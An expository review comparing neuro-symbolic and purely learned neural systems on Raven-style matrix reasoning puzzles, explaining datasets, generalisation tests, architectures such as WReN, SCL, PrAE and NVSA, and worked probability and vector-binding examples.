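# Neuro-symbolic and purely learned systems on matrix reasoning puzzles: does explicit rule structure improve generalisation?

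## Matrix puzzles and what it means to generalise on them

A matrix puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the hidden rules behind the eight visible pictures, then pick the ninth from a set of candidates, usually eight. The psychologist John Raven introduced the format in 1936 as an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Psychologists value it as a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Since 2018, AI researchers have generated hundreds of thousands of these puzzles to test how well machines reason.

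There are two main designs. A purely learned system is a neural network trained end to end to choose the answer, with no separate part that states or applies rules. A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural perception module, which turns each picture into a description such as "three small grey circles", to a reasoning module that represents the rules explicitly. The neuro-symbolic design is appealing because a rule, once stated, ought to hold for puzzles unlike the training examples. This has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how the new puzzles differ from those used in training.

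### A puzzle solved in words

In an example puzzle, each panel (a single picture) holds one or more identical shapes. The panels in the first row show one, two and three triangles. Those in the second show one, three and four squares. The third row has one circle, two circles and a gap.

The first row alone fits more than one rule, since the count might rise by one at each step or the third count might be the sum of the other two. Only the sum fits the second row, because 1, 3, 4 does not rise by a fixed step but 1 + 3 = 4. The missing panel must therefore hold 1 + 2 = 3 objects, and they must be circles because shape stays the same along each row. The candidate answers may include a panel with four circles and one with three squares. The solver has to reject both, although each breaks only one rule.

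That reasoning has three steps, and much of the research depends on distinguishing them. The solver first reads the eight visible panels, called context panels, as values such as one triangle or two triangles. It then infers which rule best explains those values (rule abduction) and applies that rule to the last row to predict the missing panel (rule execution).

### Rules, attributes and configurations

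Many of the experiments use puzzles from RAVEN, a dataset that Chi Zhang, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, released with colleagues in 2019. Zhang (2022), in *Few-shot Concept Induction through Lenses of Intelligence Quotient Tests*, describes how it works. Rules run along rows, and there are four of them:

- Constant: the value stays the same across the row.
- Progression: the value rises or falls by a fixed step of one or two from panel to panel.
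- Arithmetic: the third value is the sum or the difference of the first two, as in the puzzle above.
- Distribute three: the same three values appear in every row, in a different order.

A rule governs an attribute, meaning a property of the objects in a panel. RAVEN's five attributes are number, position, type (the shape), size and colour (a shade of grey). A rule acting on a particular attribute, such as progression on size, is an attribute–rule pair. Number and position cannot follow independent rules, because adding an object to a panel also fills another position. Objects may also be rotated, or differ from others in the same panel, and this variation is noise.

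RAVEN arranges the objects in a panel in one of seven layouts, called configurations: one centred object, a 2×2 grid, a 3×3 grid, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, one object inside another, and a small grid inside a larger object. Where a panel has two parts, such as left and right, each part follows its own set of rules, which raises the average to 6.29 rules per puzzle.

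Guessing among the eight candidates gives 12.5% accuracy. Zhang also tested college students, who averaged 84.41%, with 95.45% on the single centred object and 79.55% on the 3×3 grid. This is a rough measure of human ability, not an upper limit, because the students had practised only on puzzles with one non-constant rule and saw only examples chosen to be easy to make out. Given the true attribute values and the four rules, a simple search program answered every puzzle correctly by counting how many rules each candidate satisfied. RAVEN's difficulty therefore lies in reading the panels and finding out what the rules are.

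### Three datasets

Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind built the first of the large datasets, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), and described it in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018). Its rules are progression, three logical operations (AND, OR and XOR) and "consistent union", which is the same as distribute three, according to the review *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023). Each puzzle has one to four rules, which apply to shapes or background lines, along rows or columns. In seven of PGM's eight versions, the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in a stated way. Each version has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing.

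RAVEN is far smaller than PGM, with 70,000 puzzles spread evenly over seven configurations. The usual split is 42,000 for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing. The small size was deliberate, as Zhang argued that PGM, with only three configurations and an average of 1.37 rules per puzzle, was so large and uniform that a network might appear to reason when it was only fitting the data.

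I-RAVEN, by Hu and colleagues, keeps RAVEN's rules, attributes and split but replaces the candidate panels, because statistical patterns among RAVEN's candidates revealed the answer.

### Five kinds of novelty

An in-distribution test uses puzzles that came out of the same generator, with the same settings, as the training puzzles. An out-of-distribution test changes something. Papers on matrix puzzles often report "generalisation" for changes that have little in common:

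| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Only 2×2 grids | Side-by-side objects, nested objects and so on |
| Attribute–rule pair | Colour is always constant | Colour follows one of the other three rules |
| Two attributes that never varied along a row | Colour and size are always constant | Colour and size both follow other rules |
| Combination of values in one object | Large objects, black objects and triangles, but no large black triangle | Large black triangles |
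| Range of values | Sizes from the smaller half of the scale | Sizes from the larger half |

Małkiński and Mańdziuk point out in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2025) that a new configuration changes how the panels look but not their rules or attributes, so a good score here is mostly evidence about perception. Their dataset A-I-RAVEN moves the difficulty to reasoning. In one version, the objects along a row always share a colour during training, but in the test the colour changes from panel to panel. The system has been trained on progression in size and type, and must now apply it to colour.

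A harder form of the same test holds out two attributes together. In A-I-RAVEN, neither attribute ever changes along a row in training. PGM's "held-out attribute pairs" are different because both attributes follow rules in training, but never in the same puzzle. A system could do well on PGM's version by recombining what it has learned, but that would not be enough for A-I-RAVEN's.

New combinations of values test only the perception module. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, count 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions in RAVEN, or 6,600 possible single objects. When they withheld some combinations from training, their standard perception module could not recognise them, and a modified encoding reached up to 72%. Explicit rules cannot correct an object that the perception module has misread. A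 wider range of values tests both perception and reasoning, because the system must recognise sizes it has never seen and then reason about them.

A further test of generalisation uses a rule that never occurs in training on any attribute. In *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained systems on puzzles with only constant and progression rules and tested them on arithmetic. This is a severe test for a network that learns everything from examples, but it hardly tests reasoning in a system whose designer has already written arithmetic into the reasoning module. Similarly, attribute–rule pairs that are missing from the training data may already be built into the system. Comparisons between the two designs need to take this into account.

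### Why explicit rules might help

The expectation that rules should help is older than these datasets. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind, starting from a property of thought they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Similarly, an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that the thoughts in each pair have the same parts in a different arrangement. Networks, as they understood them, had no such parts to rearrange, so their design did not guarantee that a network with one ability would have the other.

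The psychologist Gary Marcus turned this into a narrower claim about learning. A symbolic rule operates on variables, so "copy x" works for any x, familiar or not. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, defined a network's training space as all the inputs whose individual feature values occurred somewhere in training. He argued that the standard networks of the time could not learn to extend such a rule beyond that space. He illustrates this with strings of binary digits. People who are shown that 1010 goes to 1010, 0100 to 0100 and 1110 to 1110 answer 1111 when asked about 1111. Some networks answer 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training.

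Carried over to matrix puzzles, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone who has grasped a rule can apply it to any attribute for which it makes sense.
2. A reasoning module that states the rule as an operation over variables can do so by construction. "Third value equals first plus second" treats counts and sizes alike.
3. A purely learned system can do so only if training happens to produce something equivalent, and puzzles in which colour never changes along a row give it no reason to.
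4. So on new attribute–rule pairs, a system with explicit rules should lose less accuracy than a purely learned one.

People mostly behave as premise 1 requires. Barrett and colleagues remark that someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, but might wonder what XOR on size could mean. Premise 2 holds only when the input values are correct, because a module given a misread count will correctly add the wrong numbers. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect an advantage on new combinations of values, and little reason to expect one on new configurations.

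Premise 3 is the weak point. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. A chapter in *The Architecture of Cognition* argues that thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn held, but that neural theories have yet to explain how systematic it is. Marcus himself grew more careful, and in *Relations between Variables* (2003) he rejects the flat claim that networks cannot represent rules. He argues that a network that devotes several nodes to one variable can represent a general rule but does not have to, and that the outcome depends on how its designer encodes the input.

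His notion of a training space applies more clearly to some kinds of novelty than to others. If each size has its own feature, sizes from an unseen half of the scale fall outside the space. It is less clear whether a row that runs from light to dark falls outside it for a system trained only on rows of one colour. Every shade in that row has occurred in training, so if the system encodes each panel separately, the row lies inside the training space and the 1998 argument does not strictly apply. If the encoding records the change between neighbouring panels, the row lies outside. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well purely learned systems handle new attribute–rule pairs.

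### Degrees of explicit structure

"Explicit rules" can mean quite different amounts of help from the designer. In the strongest case, the designer writes out every rule by hand, and the system only has to read the panels, decide which rule applies and use it. Hersche and colleagues call this description of every form a rule in the puzzles could take "background knowledge".

A template is a weaker kind of help. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the designer fixes the form of an equation linking the three panels of a row and leaves one term unknown. For each puzzle, the system solves for that term from the first two rows, then uses it to complete the third. Its designers call the system "semi-symbolic" because they don't specify rules such as addition, though they still define a few types of rule according to how many panels each combines.

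A structural limit on a network that contains no rules is weaker still. A relational bottleneck, for example, lets the network pass on only comparisons between objects, not the objects' own features. The network cannot memorise a particular shade of grey, because that information never reaches the later layers. It can detect only whether two shades are the same or different.

Training data can also help by including rule labels, which specify the rule governing each attribute. During training, the system learns to predict these labels alongside the answer. The training loss is the answer loss plus β times the label loss, where β sets how much the labels count. PGM's labels are less specific. Each is a string of twelve yes-or-no marks for the object types, attributes and rules present in the puzzle. A puzzle with XOR on colour and progression on number gets marks for all four, but the label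 doesn't show that XOR applies to colour.

The effect of training on rule labels varies. Barrett and colleagues found that the labels raised their best network's accuracy on PGM's in-distribution test by about 14 percentage points. On RAVEN, Zhang found that they did not change the same network's accuracy and cut a stronger network's from 59.56% to 20.71%. Rule labels also make the two designs harder to distinguish, because a purely learned system trained on them receives part of what a neuro-symbolic system gets from its designer. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained all 13 systems in their comparison on rule labels, including the purely learned ones.

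## How purely learned systems solve the puzzles

The simplest purely learned system is an ordinary image network that takes in all sixteen panels at once and outputs the number of the answer. This works badly. When Barrett and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image network, on PGM, it solved 42.0% of the in-distribution test puzzles. A ResNet that received only the candidate panels, without the context, reached 22.4%, so seeing the context added only about 20 percentage points.

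Later systems did much better, mostly because their designers built the networks to compare panels in ways that suit a matrix. The networks still had to learn the rules in training.

### Comparing panels in pairs

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, introduced the relation network to the task of answering questions about pictures, such as whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow cylinder. It works in four steps:

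1. An encoder turns each object into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. A small network, g, takes two of these vectors and produces another vector, which can describe how the two objects are related. The same g handles every pair.
3. The system adds up all of g's outputs.
4. Another small network, f, turns the total into an answer.

For a set O of objects o₁ to oₙ, this is

RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

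The weights of f and g are learned in training, so the designers don't specify which relations g should detect, but they do apply the same g to every pair of objects. An ordinary network that took all n objects as one long input would have to learn the same comparison n² times, once for each pair of positions. Because the outputs of g are summed, the order of the objects doesn't affect the result.

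Barrett and colleagues built the Wild Relation Network (WReN) on this design, naming it after Mary Wild, who worked on the original matrices with her husband, John Raven. The objects are now whole panels. To score candidate k, WReN takes the set Xₖ, made up of the eight context panels and that one candidate. A small image network encodes each panel separately and adds a tag for its position in the grid. The candidate's score is

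sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) ), summed over all y and z in Xₖ

Nine panels give 81 ordered pairs, including each panel paired with itself. WReN repeats the calculation for all eight candidates with the same weights, then converts the eight scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct candidate.

WReN reached 62.6% on the PGM test, where ResNet-50 had done badly. Some of the gain could have come from scoring candidates one at a time, so Barrett and colleagues also built a ResNet that did this. It reached 48.0%, which suggests that the pairwise comparisons also helped. According to *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), using one g for all pairs makes it hard for the network to overfit to the look of individual panels.

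Some rules are hard to detect from pairs, though. A single pair can show that two panels in a row contain the same shape, but showing that the third count is the sum of the other two takes all three panels. To detect the sum, f has to recover the evidence for it from the total of all 81 vectors. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) gives this single round of pairwise comparison as one reason for WReN's weak results.

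WReN's mistakes also came from perception. On puzzles with a single rule, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. Barrett and colleagues suspected that it could not distinguish fine differences in size, which is probably part of the explanation. But the size puzzles also drew on a harder set of rules, because in PGM size can follow a logical rule such as XOR, while the number of shapes never does.

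When Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) removed the position tags in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, WReN's accuracy on PGM fell by 23 points, or by 29 when it also trained on rule labels. They concluded that WReN had been taking a shortcut by memorising associations with positions. But the drop may only reflect missing information. Without tags, the sum is the same for any ordering of the nine panels, even one that mixes up the rows, so the network cannot tell which three panels belong together. People would also struggle without knowing where the panels go.

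### Comparing the candidates with one another

WReN scores each candidate without reference to the other seven. Zhang and colleagues thought this was a mistake, since psychologists have found that people learn concepts better by comparing contrasting cases. Their system, CoPINet, completes the matrix with each candidate in turn and computes features Fₐ for the matrix completed with candidate a. It then applies a contrast module:

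contrast(Fₐ) = Fₐ − h( Σ Fₐ′ ), summed over all eight candidates a′

The eight completed matrices share eight of their nine panels, so their features have much in common. The learned function h estimates that common part, and subtracting it leaves what is particular to each candidate. CoPINet does this at several depths of the network. Its training loss also works by contrast, pushing the correct candidate's score above a fixed baseline and the wrong ones below it.

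CoPINet also has an "inference branch" that somewhat resembles a rule module. For each of a fixed number of attributes, it picks one of a fixed number of rule types from the context panels alone. But the designers specify only how many attributes and rule types there are, and training never indicates that a given type means progression, for example. When Zhang and colleagues removed the branch, accuracy on RAVEN fell only from 91.4% to 90.0%.

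The contrast module seemed to matter far more. In a version without the inference branch and the special loss, removing the module cut accuracy on RAVEN from 86% to 21%, and Zhang and colleagues called explicit contrast "arguably a crucial factor" in machine reasoning. The flaw in RAVEN's candidates undermines that conclusion. The generator made the wrong candidates by changing attributes of the correct one, so the correct panel tends to share the most attributes with the others, and the contrast module is well suited to finding that panel.

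Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, tested whether CoPINet needs the context panels by blanking out all eight. Its accuracy on RAVEN rose from 91.4% to 95.0%. On I-RAVEN, where the answer can't be inferred from the candidates alone, its accuracy was 46.3%. The contrast module's effect on PGM, where it raised accuracy from 42% to 51%, is probably a better guide to its value.

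Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network*, moved part of the comparison from candidates to rows. Their system, DCNet, fills the third row with each candidate, which makes ten rows in all: two complete ones, r₁ and r₂, and eight possible third rows. An encoder e turns each row into a vector, and DCNet subtracts the average of the two complete rows from each possible third row:

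d(rⱼ) = e(rⱼ) − ½[ e(r₁) + e(r₂) ]

If the encoder gives similar vectors to rows with the same rules, a candidate that breaks a rule should leave a different remainder from one that doesn't. DCNet then subtracts what the eight remainders have in common, much as CoPINet does. It repeats the process for columns and scores the result.

DCNet builds in the fact that all the rows (or all the columns) of a matrix puzzle follow the same rules. It does not specify what those rules are, and it trains without rule labels. Zhuo and Kankanhalli tested it on the original RAVEN and on PGM. Because DCNet also compares the candidate answers with one another, its RAVEN score is open to the same doubt as CoPINet's.

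### Contrast between puzzles

CoPINet and DCNet compare candidates or rows within one puzzle. Contrast can also be part of the training method. In *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2020) compare whole puzzles with each other. Their method works with any network that turns a completed matrix into a vector, including CoPINet.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to give similar vectors to correctly completed puzzles that share at least one rule, however different they look. It also learns to separate these vectors from those of puzzles with no shared rule and puzzles completed with a wrong candidate. An extra loss trains it to predict the rule labels. In the second stage, the network's weights stay fixed and a single added layer learns to pick the answer from the vectors.

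All of this depends on rule labels, because without them there is no way to tell which puzzles share a rule. Małkiński and Mańdziuk also rewrote the labels to show which rule goes with which attribute, giving each complete rule, such as progression on size, its own mark. This takes 38 marks for I-RAVEN and 50 for PGM.

The better labels mattered more than the contrast. Wu and colleagues' network reached 82.8% on I-RAVEN with ordinary training, 86.9% with the old labels added, and 95.9% with the new ones. The full contrastive method reached 95.7%, no better than the new labels alone. The contrastive method did help CoPINet, raising its accuracy from 46.8% with the new labels to 57.1%. The old labels had cut CoPINet's accuracy by more than 12 points, which may help explain why earlier researchers found that rule labels did not help on RAVEN.

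Wrong candidates are essential to this kind of training too. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk left out the wrongly completed puzzles, accuracy with Wu and colleagues' network dropped to 58.0%. The network could still learn to separate puzzles with different rules, but it was no longer trained to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The method also failed on some new attribute–rule pairs. In the PGM test where no training puzzle has a rule on the colour of shapes, every version scored between 12.6% and 12.8%, about the same as guessing.

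### Reusing small networks across attributes

The network that did well with the new labels is the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). Wu and colleagues designed it with Fodor's old criticism of neural networks in mind. WReN compresses each panel into one vector and compares whole vectors, while SCL splits each vector into pieces and applies the same small networks to every piece.

For each completed matrix, SCL works as follows:

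1. An image network turns each panel into 80 numbers, in ten groups of eight.
2. One small "attribute network" processes each of the ten groups in the same way. The results make up a new set of 80 numbers for the panel.
3. For each of the 80 places in this set, SCL collects the number at that place from all nine panels. This gives 80 lists of nine numbers.
4. One small "relationship network" processes each of the 80 lists separately and returns five numbers for each.
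5. A final network turns the resulting 400 numbers into a score for the candidate.

Step 4 is the most important. Suppose the number at one place represents an object's size and the number at another represents its colour. The relationship network receives nine numbers with no indication of which attribute they describe. If it learns from size puzzles to detect a steady rise, it can detect the same rise in colour. This comes close to Marcus's idea of an operation over variables, except that SCL has to learn the operation from examples.

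Whether it works depends on what the 80 numbers come to represent, and nothing in the design forces a number to stand for size. Wu and colleagues found one that did in a trained SCL, although training had used only the correct answers. Its value was roughly 5 − 2.5 × the object's size on RAVEN's scale. They could read objects' attributes from SCL's numbers with 99.4% accuracy for puzzles with one centred object and 79.8% for 3×3 grids. A version without weight sharing did not learn at all.

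SCL reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN. With the context panels blanked out, it scored 12.2% on RAVEN, about what guessing would give, so it was not inferring the answer from the candidates alone. These results make it hard to accept the verdict in Zhang's 2022 dissertation that completely neural methods are "neither interpretable nor performative". The complaint about interpretability is stronger, because researchers had to search for the number that encodes size and could not have known in advance where it would be.

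SCL also did well on new attribute–rule pairs. Wu and colleagues withheld nine pairs, one at a time, and SCL averaged 90.0% on the puzzles that needed them, against 34.7% for CoPINet. In those experiments, however, the attribute still followed other rules during training. The sharing seems less likely to work if colour never changes along a row during training. SCL can then check that colour is constant by giving equal numbers to equal shades, without putting the shades in order, and a progression detector can't work on numbers that are out of order.

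SCL's design also draws on knowledge of how the puzzles are generated. The generators choose a rule for each attribute from a common list, mostly independently of the other attributes, and SCL applies the same relationship network to each number separately. Its designers built in the form of the rules without writing down any rule.

### Rows, columns and streams

Hu and colleagues, who made I-RAVEN, instead built the layout of the grid into their system, SRAN (first called HriNet). SRAN has separate encoders for different groups of panels, arranged in three levels that follow the structure of rows and columns, whereas WReN has to learn from the position tags which panels form a row. The built-in layout makes SRAN less flexible. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) notes that such hierarchies are specific to one kind of problem, while researchers have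 used WReN's pairwise comparisons on many kinds of visual puzzle. On I-RAVEN, SRAN scored 63.9%, well above CoPINet and well below SCL, which suggests that building in the row structure helps less than separating attributes. This comparison is rough because the systems also differ in other ways.

DRNet, introduced by Zhao, Xu and Si (2024) in *Learning Visual Abstract Reasoning through Dual-Stream Networks*, is novel mainly in its perception stage. Its design is inspired by the hypothesis that the brain processes what an object is and where it is along separate pathways. Two parallel branches encode each panel, one capturing local detail and the other spatial information. A reasoning module merges their outputs, and a "rule extractor" then processes the context panels together with each candidate answer. The extractor is a trained network with no predefined rules to choose from.

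In 2025, Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 systems under the same conditions, and DRNet had the highest accuracy on I-RAVEN, at 90.9%. A system can evidently do well on in-distribution puzzles by reading the panels better.

### Depending less on the wrong candidates

Two systems from 2025 address a weakness that affects most of these designs. In *Johnny* (2025), named after their system, Song and Yuan argue that a network trained to choose among candidates learns the boundary of a correct answer only from the wrong candidates in its training puzzles. If none of them ever had the wrong colour, for example, the network could score perfectly in training while ignoring colour. CoPINet's success on RAVEN is an extreme case of this dependence on the wrong candidates.

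Song and Yuan reject the remedy of training on every possible wrong candidate, partly because some attributes vary continuously and so have no complete list of values. Johnny instead learns a fixed set of vectors that can represent any small patch of a panel. During training it scores these vectors as well as the real candidates, and has to give low scores to those that don't belong in the answer, so in effect it also trains on wrong answers that no puzzle contained. Its reasoning module scores each patch position separately and averages the results, which is similar to the way SCL handles its 80 lists. The module is a trained network with no rules written into it, so Johnny still counts as purely learned. Song and Yuan report that Johnny outperforms earlier designs on matrix puzzles.

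Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, go further and take the choice among candidates out of the learning problem. Their Unified Conditional Generative Solver learns to predict one panel from the others. To answer a puzzle, it picks the candidate x that is most probable given the context:

p(completed matrix) = p(x | context) × p(context)

The context is the same for all eight candidates, so the most probable candidate also makes the most probable matrix. The proof is short because it defines a correct matrix as a probable one, which leaves the hard part, estimating the probabilities, to the network. That network extracts "visual concepts" from each panel and uses one shared Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each concept of the missing panel separately. Shi and colleagues cite SCL for the idea that different concepts can share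 the same rules.

This approach has the advantage of carrying over to other puzzles. In an odd-one-out puzzle, the answer is the picture that is hardest to predict from the others, so the same network can solve both kinds. Shi and colleagues trained one network on several kinds of puzzle and report that it could also reason about kinds missing from its training. Training and test puzzles differ more here than in RAVEN or PGM, where the test puzzles are always matrices. Solving new kinds of puzzle is also a different ability from applying a familiar rule to an attribute that never followed it in training, and a network that can do one may not be able to do the other.

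## How systems that are given the rules work

PrAE and NVSA are the main matrix-puzzle systems whose designers wrote out every rule by hand, so training only teaches the perception module to read the panels. Both score each rule against the context panels and apply the best one. PrAE does this by adding up probabilities case by case, while NVSA replaces most of that addition with arithmetic on long vectors.

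### Reading a panel as probabilities

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced PrAE, the Probabilistic Abduction and Execution learner, in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. Earlier symbolic programs for Raven's test worked from exact descriptions of the panels and could not handle uncertain ones. PrAE's perception module instead outputs probabilities, which its reasoning module uses in its calculations.

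A window slides over the panel, and four small image networks examine each region it covers. One estimates the probability that the region holds an object at all. The other three estimate the object's type, size and colour, assuming there is one. PrAE then combines the regions into one distribution per attribute for the whole panel. For a panel with N regions, the probability of k objects is

P(Number = k) = Σ Π P(region j is as pattern B has it), multiplied over the N regions and summed over all patterns B with exactly k filled regions

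Suppose the network sees the panel with two triangles on a 2×2 grid, from the puzzle at the start, and gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the two filled regions and 0.1 to each of the two empty ones. The true pattern then has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the five other ways of filling two regions out of four add only 0.033. A 10% chance of error in each region therefore lowers P(Number = 2) to about 0.69, with about 0.15 each for one and three objects.

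The same thing happens with type, size and colour. If a panel holds nine squares and the network is 95% sure of each, the probability that all nine are squares is 0.95⁹ = 0.63. Zhang and colleagues call their method a "double-edged sword" because it tolerates some misreading when there are few objects, but uncertainty accumulates as the number of objects grows.

### Finding the rule and applying it

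For each attribute, PrAE works out how probable each rule on its list is, given the eight context panels:

P(rule r) ∝ Σ Π P(panel i has value Sᵢ), multiplied over the eight panels and summed over all S in valid(r)

Here valid(r) is the set of all ways to assign values to the eight panels that obey rule r. In the example puzzle, the first row holds 1, 2 and 3 objects, the second holds 1, 3 and 4, and the third holds 1 and 2, followed by a gap. So (1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 4, 1, 2) is one member of valid(sum).

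Suppose the perception module is certain about four of the panels and unsure about the other four:

| Panel | True number | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2, middle | 3 | 0.9 for three, 0.1 for two |
| Row 2, right | 4 | 0.8 for four, 0.2 for three |
| Row 3, left | 1 | 0.9 for one, 0.1 for two |
| Row 3, middle | 2 | 0.7 for two, 0.3 for one |

PrAE can sum the probabilities for each row separately and multiply the results, which saves a lot of computation. For the sum rule, the first row contributes 1, because 1 + 2 = 3 is certain. The second row contributes 0.74, because it fits the rule if it is 1, 3, 4, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 1, 2, 3, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The third row contributes 1, because every possible reading of it gives a sum of at most four, which fits on the grid. The sum rule therefore scores 1 × 0.74 × 1 = 0.74.

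Progression by one also fits the first row. In the second row it fits only the misreading 1, 2, 3, which has a probability of 0.02, and in the third only the reading 1, 2, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it scores about 0.013. Every other rule scores zero. PrAE then scales the scores to add up to one, which gives the sum rule a probability of 98.3% and progression 1.7%.

To apply the winning rule, PrAE runs it on the probabilities in the third row:

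P(third = z) ∝ Σ P(first = x) × P(second = y), summed over all x and y for which the rule gives z

Three objects can come from 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, so the probability of three is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The probability is 0.27 for two objects and 0.07 for four. PrAE makes such a prediction for every attribute before it evaluates the candidate answers.

It then reads each candidate panel in the same way and picks the one closest to the prediction. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

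JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. PrAE adds up the divergences over the attributes. In the example, if PrAE reads the candidates and all the shapes with certainty, the panel with three circles scores 0.14. The panel with four circles scores 0.56 because the number is wrong. The panel with three squares scores 0.83, the sum of 0.14 for number and 0.69 for the wrong shape.

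PrAE's prediction doesn't depend on the candidates, so it cannot solve a puzzle by finding what they have in common, as CoPINet could on RAVEN. It can also produce an answer without any candidates. Zhang and colleagues passed its predictions to RAVEN's drawing program, which drew the missing panel.

### Training the perception module through the rules

The rules in PrAE are fixed formulas, so its only trainable weights are those of the four small image networks. These networks learn from the correct answers and the rule labels, without labels for the shape or size of objects.

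The answer loss starts from the divergences. PrAE turns them into probabilities, with P(answer = i) proportional to e to the power of minus candidate i's divergence, and training pushes up the probability of the correct candidate. There is one complication. In training, PrAE draws a rule at random according to the rule probabilities (in testing it takes the most probable one), and the usual method of adjusting weights cannot work back through a random draw. Zhang and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that treats the loss as a negative reward. Rules that led to a good answer become more probable, and because the rule probabilities depend on how the networks read the panels, the readings shift too. The full objective is

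minimise E[answer loss] + Σ λₐ × (rule-label loss for attribute a)

where E is the average over the rules drawn and λₐ sets how much the labels count for each attribute.

Training with the answer loss alone had difficulty converging because the networks' early readings were meaningless, and so were the rules inferred from them. Rule labels help the networks learn to read attributes such as size. If the label specifies progression on size, the formula for progression gives a high score only when the sizes read in each row rise or fall in steps, so training adjusts the readings until they do.

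Training has three stages. The first changes only the weights that detect whether a region holds an object. The second keeps those weights fixed while the networks learn to recognise type, size and colour. The third changes all the weights together using REINFORCE. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that accurate object detection was essential early on, and that once the networks could recognise the panels' contents adequately, training without the rule labels improved recognition further.

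PrAE was trained only on puzzles with a 2×2 grid, partly because summing over all valid assignments took too much computation on the 3×3 grid. Its published scores on the other six configurations are therefore for layouts it never saw in training.

### Symbols as long vectors

Hersche and colleagues designed the neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) largely to avoid that heavy computation. It uses a vector-symbolic architecture, which represents each symbol as a long, mostly random vector and uses simple operations on the vectors as operations on the symbols.

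Binding joins symbols into one item. In NVSA's perception module, the vectors consist of +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies them entry by entry. If "large" is (+1, −1, +1, −1) and "square" is (+1, +1, −1, −1), then "large square" is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The bound vector resembles neither part, but multiplying it by "large" again gives back "square", so binding loses no information.

Bundling combines several vectors into one by adding them and keeping only the signs. Unlike a bound vector, a bundle resembles each of its members. If a system only added "large", "square", "small" and "triangle", the result would be the same for a large square with a small triangle as for a large triangle with a small square. Binding each object's attributes before bundling the objects gives the two scenes different vectors.

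For RAVEN, Hersche and colleagues drew a random vector of 512 entries for each type, size, colour and position. Binding one of each gives a vector for each of the 6,600 possible single objects. The image network ResNet-18 learns to turn a whole panel into a vector close to the bundle of its objects' vectors. NVSA compares this vector with all 6,600 and adds up the similarities, for example over all triangles, to get a probability for each attribute value. It then combines these into distributions for the panel, much as PrAE does, with an extra value for panels whose objects differ.

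### Adding numbers by binding vectors

The reasoning module uses a second kind of vector with 1,024 entries, divided into four blocks of 256. Each block contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0. Binding is now done by circular convolution, which adds the positions of the 1s in corresponding blocks and starts again from 0 after 255.

Suppose the vector for the number 1, called e, has its 1s at positions 17, 200, 91 and 140. The vector for 2 is e bound to itself, which doubles the positions to 34, 144, 182 and 24 (after wrapping round). Binding the vector for 1 to the vector for 2 adds these up to 51, 88, 17 and 164, which is exactly the vector for 3. In general

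eˣ ⊙ eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ

where ⊙ stands for binding. This is fractional power encoding, so called because it also works for values between the whole numbers, although RAVEN's attributes need only whole ones. Unbinding, the reverse operation, subtracts the positions.

To represent an uncertain reading, NVSA adds up the vectors of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. In the second row of the example, the first panel is e, the middle panel is 0.9e³ + 0.1e², and the right panel is 0.8e⁴ + 0.2e³. Binding the first two gives

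e ⊙ (0.9e³ + 0.1e²) = 0.9e⁴ + 0.1e³

Vectors for different numbers have a similarity close to zero, so comparing this result with the right panel gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. PrAE reached the same number by listing the valid readings of the row one at a time. NVSA uses one binding and one comparison, however many readings there are. Its result is approximate because unrelated vectors overlap a little by chance, but the error shrinks as the vectors get longer, and NVSA sets similarities below 0.05 to zero.

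NVSA scores the sum rule by multiplying the similarities for the first two rows by a term that checks whether the third row's sum stays within the allowed range. To apply the rule, it binds the two panels of the third row and finds the number whose vector is most similar to the result.

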